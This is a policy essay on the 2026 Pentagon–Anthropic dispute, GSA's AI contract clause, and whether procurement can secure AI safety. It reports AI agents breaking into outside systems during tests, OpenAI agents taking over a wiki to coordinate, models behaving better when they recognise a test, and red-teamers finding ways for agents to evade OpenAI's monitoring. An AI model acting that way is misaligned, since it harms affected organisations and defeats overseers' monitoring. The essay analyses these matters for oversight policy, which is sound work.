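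In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March under a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude products that endanger their information systems. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The exclusion also covered contractors who had built Claude into the department's systems.

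OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but also limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by reference to existing law and department policy. If so, the two companies differed less over which uses to limit than over who could change the limits. The department could change any limit tied to its own policy by rewriting that policy, whereas changing Anthropic's prohibitions would have required both sides to agree to amend the contract.

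### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

The first argument for leaving the decision to elected officials is that they answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while a company's executives do not. Congress can forbid a weapon or a form of surveillance by passing a law that binds every agency and supplier. A supplier's own ban imposes a policy that nobody voted for, and it may differ from other suppliers' bans.

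Existing law also restricts both uses that Anthropic refused. The Constitution limits searches, and the department's own directive requires human judgment over the use of force. A contractual ban adds another restriction, which a company would have to interpret without knowing all the classified facts.

There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set their own limits. If a missile defense system uses a model to sort incoming targets and the crew has seconds to respond, an officer has no time to ask whether an automatic response counts as lethal autonomous warfare. The department argued in court that a supplier with its own limits might change or disable its model during an operation. Because contractors build models into larger systems, one company's terms could also restrict equipment that other companies made.

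Anthropic's case starts with a supplier's freedom to decide what to sell. If the government may set its own terms, as in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*, a supplier may decline them. Anthropic accepted a wide range of military and intelligence work but refused two uses. The department could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor.

Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. A developer sees how its model fails during training and testing, so it may know more about the model's reliability than the buyer does. Akerlof described the same gap in knowledge, but here the seller was warning the buyer about the product's defects.

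Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can lawfully buy location and browsing records from data brokers. Until recently, no agency had enough analysts to read them all, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. "Any lawful use" would permit this even though Congress never considered it. Government lawyers also often decide in secret what is lawful, so the term offers less protection than it seems to. On sabotage, Anthropic said it could not alter or switch off a model running inside the department's classified systems.

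The government's case is strongest for uses that Congress has considered and allowed, while Anthropic's is strongest for uses that new technology has made possible and the law does not yet address. The reliability argument should weaken as models improve, but the surveillance argument gets stronger, because a better model can extract more information from the same records.

Neither argument settles whether the designation was a reasonable response. Someone who thinks officials should decide could still consider it excessive, since the department was free to buy elsewhere. The department answers that ending its own contract would have left Claude inside systems its contractors run.

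### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order in March. In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which reviews exclusions under the 2018 law, declined to suspend the department's decision while it considered the case.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the department on 25 September 2026 by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude's continued use in the department's systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options. The ruling means that the department had the legal power to exclude Claude and enough evidence to use that power, but it does not decide whether the two prohibitions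 were good policy.

Civilian agencies have meanwhile gone back to buying from Anthropic. GSA had removed the company from its contract programs after the designation (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). On 27 October, a month after the department's victory in court, GSA announced a new agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. The Pentagon's and GSA's positions are compatible in principle, because a model too risky for a weapons system may be suitable for drafting letters.

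In this dispute, the government asked a supplier to remove restrictions and refused the product when the supplier declined. This reverses the usual pattern of procurement mandates such as "C2 by '92", under which the government asked for more protection and then often bought products that lacked it.

The refusal still did not change Anthropic's mind. At the 40% profit margin from the earlier examples, Anthropic would earn at most $80 million from a $200 million contract, and the exclusion also put its sales to defense contractors at risk. Anthropic evidently thought that giving way would do more harm, whether to its principles, its reputation or its staff's trust. The vendor's decision formula does not include such harms. But the department did not need to persuade Anthropic, because OpenAI was willing to supply it.

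### The March draft of GSA's clause

On 6 March 2026, the day the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, GSA published a draft clause for civilian contracts, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A clause in GSA's standard terms can cover suppliers to almost every agency.

The draft contained a term much like the one Anthropic had refused, under which suppliers would license their systems to the government for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also prohibit the systems from refusing requests because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the AI provider.

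GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. If an official asks how to make a nerve agent, the model may refuse because it was trained to, and the draft would not have required the supplier to change that. But many developers also run a separate filter that reads the request or the answer and blocks it. The filter enforces company policy, and the supplier can switch it off without changing the model. The draft therefore seems to have required suppliers to remove the filter whenever it blocked a lawful government request.

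Some agencies would have had good reason to want this. A laboratory that works on defenses against chemical weapons, for example, needs answers that a developer would withhold from the public. But the draft applied the same term to every buyer, including agencies that had no such need.

The draft also banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-U.S. entity had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, this would have ruled out an American model that used free software written in Europe.

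Much of the rest concerned data. The government would own everything its staff typed into a system and everything the system produced, and suppliers would not be allowed to use either to train models. Supplier staff could view this data only as far as strictly necessary, and the system would have to log each time they did. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to the supplier's employees. The draft set no similar limit on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, although an agent with too much access could also do damage.

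Suppliers would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours. The system would also have had to summarize the steps it took to answer a request, including any documents it used, so that officials could trace what it had done.

The word "safety" appeared twice in nine pages, once in a list of things the government might test for and once in a duty to report changes that weakened "safety guardrails". The text did not require testing for dangerous capabilities before a sale or protecting a model's weights from theft.

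### What suppliers' objections changed

Suppliers objected quickly, and GSA extended the comment period to 3 April. It published a second draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. The second dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" license and the ban on refusals. It would let the government use a system only for the work described in the contract and only with the features the supplier sold commercially.

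GSA also softened the ban on foreign AI. Contractors had to "maximize" their use of models under American control, but they could include incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, if these gave no foreign party control over the system.

The June draft was stricter, however, on political neutrality. It required contractors to ensure that a system followed the unbiased AI principles, where the March version had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. Many contractors resell or adapt another company's model and cannot retrain it, so they would have been promising something outside their control.

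GSA received more than 75 comments on this version. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, a data analysis company that offers other firms' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for those models. Nvidia, the chipmaker, worried about developers who publish models for anyone to download. These developers may not know that a federal contractor is using their model, and they have no contract through which to accept obligations.

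GSA issued the final text at the end of September in its memo RGO-2026-01. It used a class deviation, an authorized departure from its own purchasing regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The main terms changed as follows:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | When an LLM processes government data, but not for LLMs inside common products such as word processors | When the government buys a product with an LLM as a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
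| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors maximize use of U.S.-controlled models | Prime contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure unbiased AI principles | Contractors must ensure the principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
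| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

Several of these changes follow specific requests. In its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Government Procurement asked GSA in April to limit the clause to AI sold as a product, and the final clause generally exempts tools that contractors use internally. The Business Software Alliance asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts on neutrality. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA now applies the clause to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

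Developers of downloadable models got only part of what they wanted. GSA's exemption covers "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, but not open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights. GSA has a reasonable security argument for the distinction, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering. But few leading developers publish their training data, so the exemption may help mainly smaller research projects.

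### What remains of the neutrality rule

The final clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" and drops the list of unbiased AI principles. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to design and train a model that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity in factual answers, and the model's answers must indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University, who criticizes regulation by contract more generally, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

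GSA could not drop the subject entirely, because the president's order is still in force. Contractors must still provide documents on the unbiased AI principles when asked, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. If a model answers a question about a medical trial and adds that the trial included few women, officials could disagree about whether the addition is ideology or a useful caution about the evidence.

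A change of administration could change the clause's meaning. The Orange Book's evaluators spent years arguing over the meaning of "named objects", but they had technical reasons for preferring one reading. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on a supplier, although the final version gives them less opportunity than the drafts did.

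### What the clause offers for safety

Three terms in the final clause could help an agency that cared about severe risks. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes each.

The government may run automated tests on a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. Because the buyer does the testing, this avoids the weakness that Anderson identified in vendor-paid evaluations. Under the June draft, the government could also keep its tests secret unless it used the results against a supplier. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass. Cryptographic laboratories, by contrast, work from a published list that any vendor can prepare for.

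But the clause lets agencies test without requiring them to. It also sets no pass mark, so suppliers cannot know in advance what level of safety would be enough. Some agencies could not show that they had even read their cloud systems' audit logs, and testing an AI model takes scarcer skills than reading logs. Automated tests also cannot rule out attacks they don't try, a limit Saltzer and Schroeder would have recognized. A model may refuse 1,000 dangerous requests in a test and still comply with one that is worded differently.

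A contractor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model more biased, less accurate or less well guarded. For example, if a developer relaxed a model's refusals because customers complained that it rejected harmless chemistry questions, the agency would hear about the change and could rerun its tests.

The duty applies only to changes, though, so a model that had weak guardrails from the start would not trigger it. The term requires the contractor only to report a material change, and the contractor makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. A contractor that resells someone else's model may not learn of a change until the developer announces it.

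The strongest of these terms lets an agency suspend use "at any time". The agency no longer has to point to a performance problem, so it could stop using a model on the day researchers reported a serious flaw. Suspension also costs suppliers more under the newer usage-based pricing, because they lose income as soon as an agency stops. Under GSA's October agreement with Anthropic, agencies pay for what they use, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had moved to similar pricing the month before.

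Whether an agency would use this power depends on how easily it could do without the product. FedRAMP had doubts about GCC High but authorized it because too many agencies already relied on it. Officials can replace an email-drafting chatbot within days. An AI agent built into benefit claims processing would be much harder to remove because someone would have to rebuild the process around another model.

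The rules on changing suppliers may therefore do more for safety than their wording suggests, because an agency that can move to a competitor can more easily suspend a model it distrusts. The March draft required suppliers to let agencies export their data in a form that another system could read. It also called for reasonable efforts to keep an old model available for 30 days alongside a major new version, so that an agency could test the replacement before switching.

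None of these terms covers what a developer does before it offers a model for sale. Many of the worst risks arise at that stage, such as theft of the weights or a model escaping its developer's control during testing. FedRAMP gives some AI services priority in its reviews but does not assess whether their models are dangerous.

### Whether the clause is in existing contracts

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers could put it into new contracts before then. According to Will, each officer may decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

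GSA reaches existing suppliers mainly through the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts under which companies sell to agencies on agreed terms. GSA periodically updates the standard terms in a "refresh" and sends every contract holder a modification to sign. In April, when GSA expected to add the AI clause in Refresh 32, the law firm Bradley warned on its BuildSmart blog that holders would have 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts.

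GSA later moved the clause to Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). There appears to be no public confirmation that the refresh went out on that date. If it did, and GSA kept the 60-day limit, suppliers have until 5 January 2027 to sign, so many existing contracts would still lack the clause in early December.

A supplier that signs also accepts that the clause overrides its policies and terms of service where they conflict, as Wiley points out. This matters less than it would have in March, when the clause forbade refusals based on company policy, but GSA can change the text again. A class deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, and GSA has not said when rulemaking will begin.

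## Whether purchasing rules could secure AI safety measures

GSA's AI clause lets agencies test a model and stop using it, but agencies can still buy from developers that have taken no particular safety measures. A stricter rule could bar purchases from developers that, for example, hide serious incidents or keep no record of what their models do.

### The case for using contracts

The main attraction of purchasing rules is speed, because the government can already set terms for what it buys and needs no new statute. GSA published its first draft of AI contract terms in March 2026, and the terms took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Congress was slower. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee session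 on the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Contract terms can also spread to other customers. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* points out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and that its requirements can become de facto rules outside military systems. FIPS 140 spread this way. Some AI safety measures might spread more easily, because a developer could not confine them to a government edition. If the same model weights serve every customer, a thief needs only the least protected copy, so the developer has to protect every copy.

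Several organizations want buyers to ask for more. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector". In October, the same group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that city contracts list forbidden uses, such as using an evaluation tool to punish people without due process. The contracts would also give the city audit rights, pay for public participation and set rules for updates. These protections are worthwhile but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

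No state or European purchasing rule appears to make evidence about catastrophic risk a condition of sale. The nearest European equivalent is a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which is not itself binding law. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) compares how US federal purchasing policy and the European code treat system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The federal policy makes disclosing them optional, while the code makes them part of how developers specify and evaluate their most advanced models. A developer that already prepares evidence about catastrophic risk for Europe could give American agencies a copy with little extra work.

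### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that contracts are a poor substitute for public law. They bind only the parties who sign them, whereas a statute can bind a developer that never sells to the government. They are also made without public debate and are easy to change. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days, then announced new surveillance terms on social media after users and AI company employees protested.

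Enforcement also usually comes too late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disputes the government's conduct typically has to keep working and claim money afterward. The Pentagon has bought much of its AI through prototype agreements that fall outside the main purchasing regulation, so the parties have to negotiate even the procedure for settling disputes.

Tillipman focuses mostly on companies that want to limit what the government does. A government that wants to limit a company has more power, since it can end a contract at will. But ending a contract cannot undo harm that a model has already caused, and the government may be unable to do without the product. She cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that officials would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. The government similarly depended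 on GCC High when FedRAMP authorized it.

Agencies are also restricted in what they can ask for because they most often buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, which limits them to terms that are customary in the market, Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* If an agency adds an AI feature to its office software, the terms of the existing license usually apply. A slower purchasing process lets agencies negotiate tailored terms, but they tend to avoid it for AI. Tillipman thinks the government's failure to get adequate audit rights and transparency is a more serious problem than suppliers' limits on how it uses AI.

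The fastest ways to buy leave the least room for unusual safety terms, which weakens the argument from speed. GSA's clause covers commercial products, but GSA first dropped or softened many of the terms that suppliers found unusual.

The buyer may also not want more safety. In his January memo on AI, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes this can use purchasing power to remove safeguards. A later administration can also reverse any safety terms an earlier one wrote, though a statute would be harder to reverse.

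Supporters of purchasing rules can reply that a good statute may never pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. It also matters less that contracts bind only their signatories when there are few suppliers. In 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Including the same safety term in all four would have covered four leading American developers, though no foreign ones.

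Tillipman's argument is very strong for surveillance and the use of force, where the public needs protection from the government itself. It is weaker for disclosure requirements, because even a temporary contract term requiring disclosure would produce evidence that lawmakers could use later.

### What a contract is worth to a frontier developer

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was to run for two years with a ceiling of $200 million, or at most $100 million a year. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, so in the vendor's decision formula, g for this contract is about 0.15%. With the 40% margin from the earlier examples, the profit at stake is

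0.0015 × 0.40 × $68 billion ≈ $40 million a year

The margin is only illustrative, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

A year's profit from the contract, $40 million, could pay for incident reporting, log storage and probably a team of outside evaluators, but it would not cover a long delay. Suppose that a new model would raise revenue by 5% and that a safety requirement delays its release to all customers. Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day, so each day of delay would cost about $3.7 million in profit, and the year's profit from the contract would cover about 11 days.

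A 60-day delay would cost about $222 million. To make one such delay a year worthwhile, the rule would have to cover buyers who account for at least 0.8% of Anthropic's revenue, more than five times the contract's share. All federal agencies and defense contractors together might reach that figure. But a developer that releases several models a year could face several delays.

Private customers may react to government decisions. A lawyer for Anthropic told a court in March that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The lawyer had reason to emphasize the damage, and those customers were reacting to an exclusion order, which is much more alarming than a missing safety certificate. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, because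 demand from other customers far outweighed the loss.

But the government can offer more than money. Classified work gives a developer users and problems it cannot find elsewhere, and some influence over how the military uses AI. Officials also have intelligence about weapons programs and hostile hackers that could help a developer test its safeguards.

Reputation is harder for the government to control. According to Tillipman, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Amodei later counted the dispute among the decisions that had cost the company money but made AI safer. Refusing to report serious incidents would be much harder to defend in public than Anthropic's refusal was. So for modest safety requirements, reputation may put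 more pressure on companies than revenue does.

Competition also helps the buyer. An agency choosing among four suppliers can insist on a requirement as long as one of them accepts it, but if all four refuse, the agency has to drop the requirement or go without a model.

### Which requirements an agency could check

Some safety requirements are like the features in class C2, which an examiner could check directly, but others would require an agency to prove that something dangerous is absent.

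| Requirement | How an agency could check it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | Compare the reports with incidents that come to light later | Incidents that nobody has noticed |
| Keep logs of what models do | Ask for records from randomly chosen dates | Whether anybody reads them |
| Publish evaluation results | Read the results and repeat some of the tests | Whether the model behaves the same way outside tests |
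| Show that a model has no dangerous misalignment | No settled method exists | Whether the model is safe |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the value of logs. Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests because a configuration error gave the models internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored transcripts and found three incidents. In August, Anthropic staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, when they found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

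Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar severity. That result depends partly on how well it judges the behavior of Claude models. But Anthropic could hardly have found the January incident without the stored transcripts, and it found the missing set only because it was preparing material for an outsider.

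A duty to report incidents would address a different failure, late disclosure. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. If OpenAI's contract had set a 72-hour reporting deadline, as GSA's March draft did for security incidents, and the term had covered the developer's own tests, months of silence would have been an obvious breach.

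A reporting deadline does little about problems that the developer has not noticed. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had missed the gap and disclosed it only later. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents.

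Published test results are also easy to check but harder to interpret. A model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the limitations of its own assessment. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point in a March review of an earlier report. An agency that reran the same tests could get the same misleading results.

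Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to pass the test. Cotra thinks companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify, and that better evidence has to come before standards.

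A contract that required "no dangerous misalignment" would therefore be unenforceable, or would lead suppliers to sign a promise they could not know to be true. An agency could instead require evidence of what the developer tested, how it monitors its models and which incidents it has had. This would be closer to Cotra's proposal, and an inspector could check whether the developer had supplied the evidence.

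### What outside evaluators could establish

Expert evaluators have had more success testing specific safeguards than judging whether a model is safe. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI gave them access to its internal code and the monitor's instructions, and about a dozen of its researchers and engineers answered their questions.

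They tried to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They found several ways to evade it. They also found that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

A company can fix faults like these, and another test can show whether it has. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Rein and Kaufman examined the system only as it stood on 21 July, so an agency would need a new test before relying on that statement.

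In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

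The reviewers' agreement is therefore a poor basis for a long contract. If a model is safe mainly because of what it cannot do, a more capable version needs a new assessment. The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that relied on the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

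The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company redacted nothing. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

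Government evaluators might avoid part of this problem, because officials can read trade secrets without publishing them. But Cotra points out that publishing the evidence lets outside scientists judge whether the evaluators did a good job. If only officials saw the evidence, a company could benefit from a lenient evaluator and few people would notice.

Experts can also disagree after seeing the same private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A contracting officer would have found it very hard to enforce a contract term that depended on that threshold.

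Amodei proposed in September that frontier companies give embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, lasting access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, though a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

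A purchasing rule could help with the last of these objections. If an agency made evaluators' access a condition of the contract, a developer that withdrew access would lose the contract. The agency could also choose and pay the evaluators, which would avoid the problem Anderson described, of vendors shopping for lenient examiners. It would still have to find enough qualified evaluators, and the shortage of assessors for CMMC suggests this could take years.

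### Approving a model or approving a developer

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, it would release about two more models during even the five-week review that GSA advertised for cloud services. A queue like the one for FIPS 140 would leave agencies with models more than a year old.

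The alternative is to review the developer. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release. METR had tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI. *The urban right to AI* recommends a similar approach for cities, with periodic reviews and agreed conditions for taking a system out of service.

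A review of the developer has the same weakness as the software attestation form, because good practices do not guarantee a safe product. An agency could therefore combine the two methods by reviewing each developer twice a year, running a short set of automated tests on every new version, and reopening the full review early if a model was much more capable than the last. This would be faster than a full review of every model and would catch some problems that a review of the developer's practices would miss. The difficult part would be agreeing on what counts as "much more capable", as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests.

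### Models that agencies never buy

A rule about purchased systems does not cover a model that a developer keeps for itself. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that its *Risk Report* calls Model 2. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which the company had released. Safety terms in a contract for Mythos 5 would not have applied to Model 2 unless they covered Anthropic's own use of AI.

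This is a serious gap, because developers use their strongest models to write code and run experiments, often with access to their own systems. Anthropic argued that, for the kinds of misalignment it considered most likely to matter in practice, catastrophic harm from customers' use was "unlikely compared with internal usage". If so, a rule that covers only products would leave out most of this risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested at the time, not working for a customer.

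Companies' own policies may not fill the gap either. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies for a living, criticized Anthropic's newer compliance framework, saying it contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Purchasing rules can cover a supplier's internal conduct, however, as the Defense Department's security requirements for contractors do. An AI contract could require a developer to keep logs of its internal agents, report serious incidents during tests and admit evaluators before it starts using a much stronger model. Such terms would cost the developer more and might be harder to defend in court. A president who imposed them without Congress would have to connect them to economy or efficiency in purchasing, which is easier for terms about the product an agency buys than for terms about a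 model it may never see.

### The 2026 framework for access before release

The federal government also has a way to examine models without buying them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

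It had reason to. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has to withdraw its best models loses income from private customers as well as federal sales, whereas ignoring a contract term puts only its federal sales at risk. This makes g in the formula far larger than any contract could.

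The framework also applies earlier than a purchasing rule, since officials can find a dangerous capability before anybody can buy the model. But its timetable depends on release, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the government saw it. If Google kept to its autumn pace and officials used the full 30 days, they would be examining about two of its models at any time.

Tillipman's complaints about public accountability apply at least as strongly here. GSA published its drafts, but by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what officials test for or what result would lead them to delay a release.
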